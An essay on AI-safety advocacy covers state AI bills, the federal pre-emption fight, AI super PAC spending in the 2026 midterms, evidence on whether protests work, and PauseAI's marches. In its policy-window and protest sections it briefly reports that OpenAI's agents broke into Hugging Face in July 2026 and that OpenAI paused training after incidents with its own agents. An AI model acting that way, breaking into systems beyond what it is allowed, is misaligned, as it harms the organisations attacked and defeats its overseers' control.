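Volunteers had a clearer part in California's two bills. In 2024, Encode was one of three organisations that sponsored SB 1047, the most closely watched AI bill in the country at the time. Sponsors in California help to shape and promote a bill. Encode later sponsored SB 53 as well. Sneha Revanur, who had no career in law or machine learning, founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with an algorithm for scoring defendants.

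It is harder to say what difference Encode made to the bills. SB 1047 had other sponsors and a determined author, Scott Wiener, and both chambers passed it by wide margins before Governor Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, as had Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The experiments on constituents offer little help in understanding a decision like that, made by one governor with presidential ambitions and under pressure from the state's biggest industry.

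Experts did most to shape the next bill, SB 53, because Wiener based it on the suggestions of Newsom's panel. Encode and its allies kept campaigning between the veto and the new bill. SB 53 succeeded with a similar coalition behind it, but it was less demanding and met less opposition. Some AI companies accepted it, and Anthropic endorsed it. The weaker text probably contributed more to its success than anything volunteers did, though there might have been no second bill if nobody had kept pushing for one.

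In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who has a computer science degree, co-wrote the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then had six months to sign it, veto it or negotiate changes. In December, more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign it unchanged, The Verge reported. She signed it that month, but only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. The final act still requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

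The parents did not get what they asked for. Their letter may have made a veto harder, since Hochul was about to run for re-election and governors don't like to disappoint parents. But industry lobbyists also wanted changes and got some, and outsiders can't tell how close she came to a veto. Parents did have an advantage over AI safety researchers, because few voters would have seen the researchers as people like themselves.

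### The fight over pre-emption

State laws last only as long as Congress lets them. Under the US constitution a federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject, and much of the AI industry wants one national rulebook to replace the states' rules. The main steps so far are these:

- On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
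- On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cut some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones.
- In June 2026 two members of the House circulated a draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.
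- On 23 July the same two members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
- On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version in which stricter state laws would survive.

Most of these dates come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). After a year of attempts, Congress has not passed a statute that overrides state AI laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

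The Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws was too lopsided for any one call on the last day to have decided it. The contest took place in the days before, when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, agreed to a shorter ban with its main supporter, Ted Cruz, and then withdrew. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected, along with groups that campaign for children's safety online. Citizens who rang Blackburn's office that weekend may have helped, but calls to senators who already opposed the ban probably made little difference. Few of the people who defeated the ban were thinking about extinction, but the vote kept states free to pass laws that address it.

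State politicians have since done much of the campaigning. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House. His own bill would have made the largest developers publish safety plans, and it passed a committee unanimously. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there. In a June primary, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Voters had many reasons for their choice, but the White House's opposition to his bill did not stop him from winning. He plans to bring the bill back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

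Supporters of pre-emption have a serious argument. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the panel described by Keith that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small businesses, and that a company may leave a state where compliance is too difficult. Someone worried about extinction could agree and want a single strong federal law. The danger for them is a weak federal law that cancels stronger state ones. Trahan's change removes most of that danger, if it survives.

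The executive branch can also weaken state laws without a vote. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and in May 2026 its governor signed a milder replacement before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) cites a privacy group's view that the new version drops many important testing requirements. People who campaign for a law therefore have to keep defending it after it passes, which is dull work and probably neglected.

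### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI regulation in the elections of 3 November. Public First, funded partly by Anthropic and its chief executive, wants stricter regulation. Leading the Future, which has taken large sums from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that would override state laws. NDTV Profit published a syndicated report of both networks' results.

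| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | more than $63 million, by its own count | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate overstates its influence, because the group gave widely to candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The riskier candidates Leading the Future backed often lost. It spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other general-election candidate, and she lost a seat that her party normally holds easily.

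The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is not simply a warning to other legislators that writing an AI law can end a career. The primary seems to have hurt Leading the Future too. Staff at OpenAI objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, and the network spent much less in the autumn.

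Two state legislators who wrote AI laws, Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, reached Congress with Public First's support. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Rutinel unseated a Republican, Gabe Evans, whom Public First's network had spent $600,000 opposing. AI money probably did not decide either race, since Wiener ran in heavily Democratic San Francisco and Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats that year. Its benefit may be two members of Congress who know the subject and will owe something to people who care about it.

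These sums are discouraging for a volunteer, since Public First spent an average of $3.7 million per candidate and a private donation of $100 adds almost nothing to that. But money was not the only influence on politicians. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, quoted in a syndicated report in NDTV Profit, says members of Congress will fear voters on this issue much more than they fear pro-AI spending. Byron Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation even though Leading the Future supported him with over $2 million in the race for governor of Florida.

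The new Democratic majority will have 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes, so advocates will have to win over at least four Republican senators, and more to override a veto by Trump. Constituents of a few moderate Republicans may therefore have more influence over federal AI law than anyone else.

### What worried the voters

Pollsters seem to disagree about how much AI mattered on election day. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

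The most likely explanation is that the pollsters asked different questions. People asked to name the one issue that decided their vote will say prices or the state of democracy. People asked to rate data centres on their own can call them important without putting them above anything else. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) fits this explanation, reporting that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Buchanan's own respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

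In the NBC poll two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, but that does not mean they fear extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, in which 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers, the only one of these answers with much connection to safety. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres had come to stand for fears of losing jobs to AI and of rising energy prices.

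Voters take extinction seriously when pollsters raise it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a 2025 poll in which 30% of American adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and a further 34% wanted to wait for confirmation that people could control it. A majority called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to build it. The pollsters released these results alongside a statement calling for a ban, and a question that mentions extinction invites a worried answer. The public would probably accept a law against superintelligence, but few people would vote for or against a politician because of one.

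Ordinary citizens changed the law directly in November, when voters in 41 local ballot contests decided whether to limit data centres and the side opposing development won 40. Those votes may slightly slow the building of AI systems if companies cannot build data centres elsewhere. Someone concerned about extinction could reasonably join such a campaign for the allies and the experience, but one town's rule about water and noise is unlikely to make any AI system safer.

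### Shocks and the people who are ready for them

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, a worked-out proposal exists, and politicians have a motive to adopt it. He called such a moment a policy window. A disaster can make people recognise a problem and give politicians a motive overnight, but nobody can write a good bill, find a sponsor and win the trust of a dozen legislators' offices that quickly. Windows also close as news coverage moves on, so groups that did this work beforehand are in the best position to use them.

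The summer of 2026 followed this pattern closely. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, which moved AI up the agenda in Congress, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In September Jacob Coxon, who worked at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, called the outcry "a prime opportunity" and said ControlAI had spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices. On 23 and 24 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Both bills are still in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for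 AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Having a proposal ready helps anyone, including people with other aims. The FRONTIER Act reached the House a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but a draft with limits on state laws had already circulated in June. A legislator who wanted to act on rogue agents that month could have supported a bill that also stopped states from doing more.

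When a policy window leads to action, the contributions of several people may each have been necessary. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said that controlling the technology would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The 70 lawmakers who wrote to him in September had asked for something close to the G20 commitment. But he cited a briefing from the government's AI Security Institute and an AI-assisted cyberattack on the welfare department. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He did not adopt the ban. ControlAI may have made the idea of a G20 agreement familiar to him, or he may have reached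 it without any help from campaigners.

Some invented numbers show why this makes campaigns so hard to judge. Suppose each year has a 20% chance of a shock big enough to make a new law possible, and no law passes without one. After a shock, the chance of a good law is 15% if a group has a bill and a sponsor ready, and 5% without the group. The group's work then adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a law in any given year (0.2 × 0.10). In four years out of five, on average, there is no shock and the group has no law to show for its work. Even when a law passes, there is a one in three chance that it would have passed without the group.

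It makes more sense for a donor to judge this group by what it has ready than by its recent results. That means asking whether it has a draft bill that lawyers have checked, legislators who return its calls, and members in the right districts who will phone those legislators when needed. Judging by results would lead a donor to close the group in a quiet year or give it too much credit just after a success. Volunteers can supply the members before anything has gone wrong.

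## Do protests work, and what have AI protests achieved?

Large peaceful protests have sometimes changed how people vote, but most of the big American protests of recent years changed very little. Protests about existential risk from AI are far smaller, and the largest have drawn hundreds of people. No government or company has agreed to the general pause in AI development that protesters usually demand. But joining a march takes an afternoon and no training, so even a modest effect could justify going.

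### Rain as a natural experiment

Researchers can't simply compare places that had protests with places that didn't to measure their effect, because people protest where they already care about the issue. Daniel Hungerman, an economist who studied the first Earth Day in 1970, said on an American Economic Association podcast that Boulder, Colorado, probably held a much bigger celebration than Gary, Indiana. He said it would be a mistake to attribute every later difference between the two cities to Earth Day.

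Rain gets round this problem because it keeps some people at home and falls without regard to their politics. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used it to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009 it held rallies in more than 500 counties. The method has five steps:

1. Madestam and colleagues sorted 2,758 counties into 588 where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day and 2,170 where it stayed drier.
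2. They compared counties that had the same chance of rain in April, judging by past weather. Some regions are always wetter and may vote differently, so only the luck of the day counts.
3. They measured how much rain shrank the crowds. On average 0.16% of a county's population protested, and rain cut that by 0.082 percentage points, or about half.
4. They compared later votes. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 points higher in dry counties.
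5. They divided the difference in votes by the difference in crowds. Since 1.04 ÷ 0.082 is about 12.7 (12.6 before rounding), each extra protester went with roughly 12 extra Republican votes.

The division is valid only if rain affected votes through crowd size alone. Madestam and colleagues accept that this may be wrong, since a wet rally may also inspire people less or attract fewer reporters. In that case, the figure of 12 combines the effect of a bigger crowd with the effects of a more inspiring rally and more press coverage. The comparison in step 4 would still show that the rallies mattered.

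Another problem is that neighbouring counties get rain together. If a storm happened to cover a few states that were already drifting towards the Democrats, rain would seem to have reduced the Republican vote. To check how often this happens by chance, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008. Rain on these placebo dates cannot have kept anyone away from a rally in 2009, so any apparent effect is noise. Only 1% of the placebo dates appeared to affect crowd sizes as much as the real date did. For the Republican vote, 9.1% gave an effect at least as large in either direction, and 3.7% gave one that large in the expected direction. The evidence that rain shrank the rallies is very strong, and the evidence that it reduced the Republican vote is good but weaker. As another check, rain on the 2009 rally date did not predict how counties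 had voted in 2008.

Placebo tests can also cast doubt on a study's findings. *Do Protests Work?* (Michael Dickens, 2025) reviews a study by Klein Teeselink and Melios that used rainfall to estimate the effects of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. Six of the nine placebo periods they tested produced statistically significant effects, and rain in a fortnight a month before the protests seemed to matter almost as much as rain during them. The researchers suggest this is because wet springs tend to run into wet summers. Dickens was not convinced and left the study out of his calculations.

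### What the Tea Party rallies changed

The estimate of 12 votes is uncertain and plausibly ranges from about 4 to 21. Even four would mean that protesters influenced people who did not attend. Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies seem mainly to have got sympathisers to vote. However, a survey shortly before the election also found a shift in opinion, with people in dry districts about six percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly, compared with an average of 12%.

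Much of the effect probably came from what people did after the rally. For every 100 extra protesters in 2009, a county had about nine more local organisers by the following summer and 79 more protesters at the next year's rallies. Donations to a Tea Party fund also rose. This may be because protests introduced people to each other, since interviews by other researchers, cited by Madestam and colleagues, found that the founders of many local groups first met at a protest.

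Politicians responded too. In 2010, members of Congress from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative pressure group scored. Democrats from those districts were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire before the election, perhaps because some expected to lose.

The Tea Party had advantages that few new movements have. A television presenter's rant had made its name famous, national organisations helped to build it, and people who left its rallies angry about taxes knew they could vote for a major party in November.

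### The Women's March, Earth Day and the 1960s

Dickens also reviewed a study by Larreboure and González (2021) of the Women's March of January 2017. Rain did not predict how many people marched, so they had an algorithm choose a combination of other weather measurements that did. In the 2018 House elections, turnout rose and female candidates of both parties won a larger share of the vote where the weather had favoured marching. Dickens calculated that the candidates' share rose by about 2.5 points. This is weaker evidence than the Tea Party study, because researchers who can choose among many kinds of weather are more likely to find an effect by chance. Dickens also noted that the paper gives two slightly different figures for its main result.

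The best evidence that protests can have lasting effects comes from Earth Day. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) found that people in places with unusually bad weather on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, cared less about the environment 10 to 20 years later. The difference was largest among those who had been of school age. These places also had more carbon monoxide in the air and more babies with birth defects. Dickens thinks the carbon monoxide result may be luck, since it was the only clear one among five pollutants. He finds the birth defects result much stronger, because rain on Earth Day predicted them and rain on other days did not.

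Earth Day, however, differed from a march on a company's office. Much of it took place in schools and colleges, where teachers and students held classes about pollution. The result may show that teaching children about a problem is effective, and an AI safety group could do that without protesting.

Protests can also backfire. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied how black-led protests in the 1960s and early 1970s affected news coverage, speeches in Congress, public opinion and votes. He used rainfall as a natural experiment to estimate the effect of violent protests. According to Dickens, they reduced the Democrats' share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, but Wasow had no natural experiment for these, and Dickens notes that protesters may have chosen places that were already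 moving that way.

### Combining the studies

Three of the studies relate votes to crowd size, but Dickens had ruled out the one on Black Lives Matter because of its placebo results. He pooled the other two, on the Tea Party and the Women's March, to estimate how many percentage points vote share changes for each additional 1% of the population that protests. The Tea Party study gives 18.8 and the more cautious version of the Women's March study gives 9.6. The pooled estimate is about 12, with a standard error of 4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 20. At 12, a protest that drew one resident in a thousand would shift the vote by 1.2 points.

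An average of only two studies is weak evidence, and researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. A critic of Social Change Lab's research project *Protest movements* pointed out that if researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would give significant results by luck, and a reader who saw only those would think it worked. Dickens tested for this problem by adding an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. His estimate fell to 6.4 with the same standard error, so it no longer rules out zero. The test is deliberately harsh, since it assumes that one good study is missing for every one that exists.

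Dickens still puts the chance that protests work in some circumstances at 90%. But when he pooled peaceful and violent protests on a broader measure of votes, the average gain fell from 1.6 points to 1.1, and the chance that a protest does harm rose from almost nothing to about 20%. He discloses that he gave money to PauseAI US, which organises AI protests, and would prefer to find that protests work. His review dates the election in the Tea Party study to 2012, but it was the 2010 midterm.

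### Fourteen movements that mostly changed little

In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) avoided studying only famous successes by searching a database of about 110,000 American protests and similar events from January 2017 to May 2022 for sudden waves. They found 14, including several women's marches, climate strikes, the March for Our Lives against gun violence, Black Lives Matter and a small wave against war with Iran. They tracked tweets, Google searches and several large surveys, one of which interviewed about 1,000 Americans a day for a year and a half.

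The main difficulty is that an event often sets off both a protest and a change in opinion. After a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, many people would have thought harder about racism even if nobody had marched. Gethin and Pons therefore checked whether national opinion shifted when each wave of protests began, repeated the check for six waves that no particular event had set off, and compared counties with many protests to counties with few.

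Tweets and searches about the protesters' cause rose sharply, then returned to normal within two weeks. People's policy views and voting intentions barely changed, and in most cases the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect. The Black Lives Matter protests were the exception. Views on race became more liberal and support for the Democrats rose, although some of these findings depended on the statistical method.

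Crowd size cannot explain why Black Lives Matter was the exception. The first Women's March drew more than 4 million people, and Gethin and Pons count three movements with more participants than Black Lives Matter. They suggest that exceptional national news coverage may explain it. The revised version of their paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, also covers election results and legislation. Black Lives Matter again stands out because it led to more legislative activity on race. Gethin and Pons take this as a sign that protests that break rules achieve more than orderly ones. They also found that protests generally did not provoke a political backlash unless they became violent.

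### How both findings can be right

The simplest explanation is that most protests do little and a few do a lot. Researchers tend to study protests that seem to have mattered, such as the Tea Party rallies, while Gethin and Pons included forgotten ones too. If one wave in 14 has a real effect, a review of famous cases will make protests look more effective than a survey of all waves will.

The studies also measured different things. The Tea Party rallies raised Republican votes mostly without reducing Democratic ones. Someone who had always disliked taxes, but started voting and running a local group after a rally, would answer a survey about taxes the same way as before. The Women's March could have helped female candidates without changing anyone's opinion on abortion. This difference in what was measured explains only part of the gap, because Gethin and Pons also asked people whether they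 intended to vote and found no general effect on that either.

Surveys taken within months of a march would miss a rise in concern that takes ten years, like the one after Earth Day. Rainfall studies and comparisons of counties also cannot detect a protest's effect if national television spreads it equally everywhere, because opinion then changes by the same amount in wet and dry counties. Gethin and Pons's national comparison could detect that effect, but only if opinion moved suddenly.

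Organisation is the difference that matters most to campaigners. Gethin and Pons point out that many recent movements formed quickly on social media and had no stable leadership, whereas the Tea Party rallies brought people into local groups that met regularly for the next year and a half. If that is why the rallies worked, organisers should judge a march partly by how many marchers come to the next meeting.

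### Do radicals help moderates?

Some activists accept that the public will dislike them and hope to make a more moderate group look reasonable. Sociologists call this kind of benefit to moderates a positive radical flank effect. The best-known recent test involved Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022 to demand an end to new oil and gas projects. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) reports surveys of about 1,400 British people before and after the blockade. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to feel closer to Friends of the Earth.

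A rise of 2.6 points is small, and the survey had no control group of people whom the blockade could not have reached. The critic of *Protest movements* had raised another problem with earlier British surveys of this kind, which a control group would not solve: people may give the answers they think the researchers want, and a protest can itself change how strongly they do so.

If the effect is real, it depends on people already knowing a moderate group. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century. Few British people could name a moderate AI safety organisation, so a radical AI group might become the only one they have heard of.

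### From familiar causes to an unfamiliar one

Dickens notes that the protests in his review were all large, nationwide and American, and that none asked for anything far outside ordinary politics. Marches to stop AI from causing human extinction share none of these features, except that a few take place in the United States.

Protests may do more for an unfamiliar cause than for a familiar one. By 2017 almost every American had an opinion about Donald Trump and women's rights, so a march had few undecided people to persuade. Far fewer people have considered whether AI could kill everyone, and at the Harvard talk on the subject newcomers raised their estimates of the risk far more than experts did. But those newcomers had listened to an argument for an hour, so a march that shows passers-by only a slogan may have less effect.

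The other differences count against AI protests. In the Tea Party study, newspapers ran about 20–25% fewer articles that week where rain had shrunk the rallies, probably because editors ignore small crowds. Small crowds may also reassure politicians. In one theory that Madestam and colleagues discuss, a protest works by showing leaders how many people care enough to give up their time. If so, a minister who sees 300 people march in a city of 9 million may conclude that hardly anybody does. Madestam and colleagues think this theory cannot fully explain their results, but it is still a concern for very small protests.

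The pooled estimate implies that small protests have little effect on votes. The 300 marchers amount to about 0.003% of London's population, roughly a fiftieth of the average turnout at the Tea Party rallies. At the pooled estimate of 12 percentage points for each 1% of the population, they would shift the vote by 0.04 points, and at Dickens's lower estimate by 0.02. Even that assumes there is a candidate who wants to pause AI, and in most places there isn't one.

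A small movement has the advantage that it could test its protests with a randomised experiment, which nobody can do with a movement of millions. If volunteers in 20 towns were ready to hold a rally, they could hold rallies in ten towns chosen by lot, then survey people and count new members in all 20.

### Technologies that protesters helped to stop

Campaigners who want a pause in AI development often point to Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops. American shipments of modified soya reached Europe in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Activists blocked deliveries and pulled up trial crops, and a jury later acquitted 28 Greenpeace protesters who had been tried for destroying a crop in Norfolk. By 1999 British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand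 products. That June, five governments said they would block new approvals, and the European Union approved no new modified crops until 2004. European farmers still grow very few.

This is an impressive result for a movement with little money and a powerful industry against it, but several things made it easier. People had just learned that officials could be wrong about food, shoppers could buy unmodified food at almost the same price, and supermarkets lost nothing by offering it. By contrast, people who use a chatbot at work every day would notice its absence. Europe's refusal also did not stop farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina from planting modified soya on a huge scale, though Europeans who objected could still avoid eating it. Nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe this way, so a ban in one region would help only if it slowed the leading companies or led to an international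 agreement.

The campaign against nuclear power in Germany took much longer. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and the reactor was never built. The movement helped to create the Green party, which entered government in 1998 and passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government weakened that law in 2010 but reversed its decision months later, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. The last German reactors closed in 2023. France did not close reactors because of Fukushima, and it had no comparable movement in a position to demand closures. The accident therefore seems to have changed German policy because decades of protest had prepared people for it.

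Giugni's *Useless Protest?*, a systematic study of the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements from the 1970s to 1995, is less encouraging than these two examples. He concluded that the movements had little if any effect on policy by themselves, and that protesters need public support and allies in government at the same time. About a million people joined the peace movement's rally in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, but governments did not agree to one. Countries have also restricted some technologies without much protest. Dozens banned the cloning of human babies after Dolly the sheep was born, mainly because scientists and legislators agreed with each other and few people wanted human cloning.

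Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which people challenged a company or public body over an AI system. They chose well-documented cases, so the sample cannot give a success rate. They found that success was often partial or reversible, and that it depended on whether people could point to a tangible harm, build a coalition and offer an alternative. In 2020, British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their school-leaving grades. The students could show who had lost a university place, and ministers could instead use the grades that teachers had predicted. Campaigners against extinction from AI do badly on most of these conditions, because the harm is in the future and their alternative is to go without the technology.

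### The AI protests so far

PauseAI, the best-known protest group on existential risk, wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe. Its British branch organised the London march of November 2026, and Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported that "hundreds" of people took part. The newspaper also reported that more than 300 people marched in February from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. It does not say who counted, so both figures may come from the organisers. Transformer made its own estimate of the turnout at Stop the AI Race, the San Francisco march.

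| Protest | Size | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strikes, San Francisco and London, September 2025 | A handful of people | Anthropic should stop racing to build advanced AI; Google DeepMind should stop releasing new frontier models if its rivals did | Neither company agreed |
| London, February 2026 | More than 300 | Heads of AI companies should publicly support a pause | No company paused in response |
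| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, March 2026 | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Companies should commit to a pause if their rivals did too | No company made the commitment |
| Berlin, September 2026 | Few, according to the Walsroder Zeitung | A slowdown in AI development | No slowdown in German or EU law |
| London, November 2026 | "Hundreds" | A pause and tighter regulation | The British government set up a cabinet committee on AI but backed no pause |

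The hunger strikes show that even a few protesters can attract press coverage by enduring serious hardship. Guido Reichstadter went about a month without food outside Anthropic's office, and Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the San Francisco march, fasted outside Google DeepMind's. Newspapers covered the strikes, but would have been very unlikely to cover two men handing out leaflets. The coverage did not bring either man's demand closer to being met, and few people can or should copy the method.

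Trazzi asked each company to promise to pause if all the others did, which was cleverer than a plain call to stop. A company can make that promise without falling behind its rivals, so refusing makes it look reckless. But the promise commits it to almost nothing, because it can expect that some other company will refuse. The promise would mean much more if the companies also agreed on how to check one another.

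### What the summer of 2026 changed

By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay calling for AI companies to coordinate the pace of their progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). OpenAI had also paused some of its training. These steps fall well short of the moratorium that PauseAI wants, but they are close to the coordination that the San Francisco marchers demanded in March.

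The protests are unlikely to have been the main cause of OpenAI's pauses, because each pause followed an incident with the company's own agents. According to the Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), the group held its Berlin rally just after the executives had spent a weekend warning about superintelligence, the opposite of the order campaigners hope for. The rally was one of the first of its kind in Germany, and the newspaper asks in its headline why worry about AI leads so few people to protest.

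Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month drew attention in a way that a march could not, because he was an insider and his warning that AI could kill everyone cost him money. He left before his shares in the company had vested. Protesters outside an office may encourage people like him to leave by showing that they would have support. But neither he nor the marchers have made public any evidence that protests influenced his decision, and employees already read about the same dangers at work every day.

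Turnout at the two London marches was discouraging. The attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for restraint all came between them, so the year seemed ideal for recruitment, yet reported attendance went from "more than 300" to "hundreds". Attendance may have doubled, but it did not grow on the scale of Black Lives Matter, when people protested in 1,381 American counties. Sign-ups to PauseAI could have grown faster than its marches, since joining a mailing list is easier than travelling to London. But a jump in sign-ups after July would mostly reflect the news, and campaigners could not credit it to the marches without comparing towns that had held one with towns that had not.

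The marchers have not taken the advice to talk about everyday harms either. The three people Yeni Şafak quotes from the latest London march all spoke about extinction or the danger to all humans, and one conceded that his fears sounded "very crazy and very science fiction". Speaking this way probably keeps the crowd small, but it also means that the people who come are worried about existential risk and might stay involved after news coverage fades.

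PauseAI's most useful members may do more away from the marches than at them. Two of them helped an MP prepare a debate in the House of Commons, which is a clearer achievement than anything in the table. In Berlin, Benjamin Schmidt gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign full time. He had assumed that superintelligence was at least 50 years away and that somebody else would deal with it. He changed his mind after seeing ChatGPT and AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, rather than because of a march, but an existing group gave him a way to act on his concern.

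At the Tea Party's rate of about nine organisers for every 100 extra protesters, 300 marchers would produce about 28 organisers. That is an optimistic guess for a movement without a party or a television channel behind it. But 28 people who each ran a local group and rang their representatives would matter far more to a movement of this size than the 0.04 percentage points of the vote.

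## Can advocacy make the risk worse?

Some advocacy may raise the risk. The most serious accusation is that warnings about advanced AI inspired people to build it, and it is better supported than most of the others. Critics also fear that advocacy will make AI safety one political party's cause, draw attention away from present harms, encourage violence, erode public trust or lead to bad laws.

### Did warnings help to start the race?

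In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people might destroy them while pursuing an unrelated goal. According to Transformer, the book partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off the current AI race. The founders' own statements support a slightly weaker claim, that fear of dangerous AI was one of their main motives and the book was one source of that fear.

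Two of the founders certainly admired Bostrom's book. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early the next year Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He compared the danger to people washing bacteria off their hands without wishing them harm, and called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

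On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not" and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman did not mention Bostrom, but his reasoning is the kind that Holden Karnofsky fears warnings will prompt.

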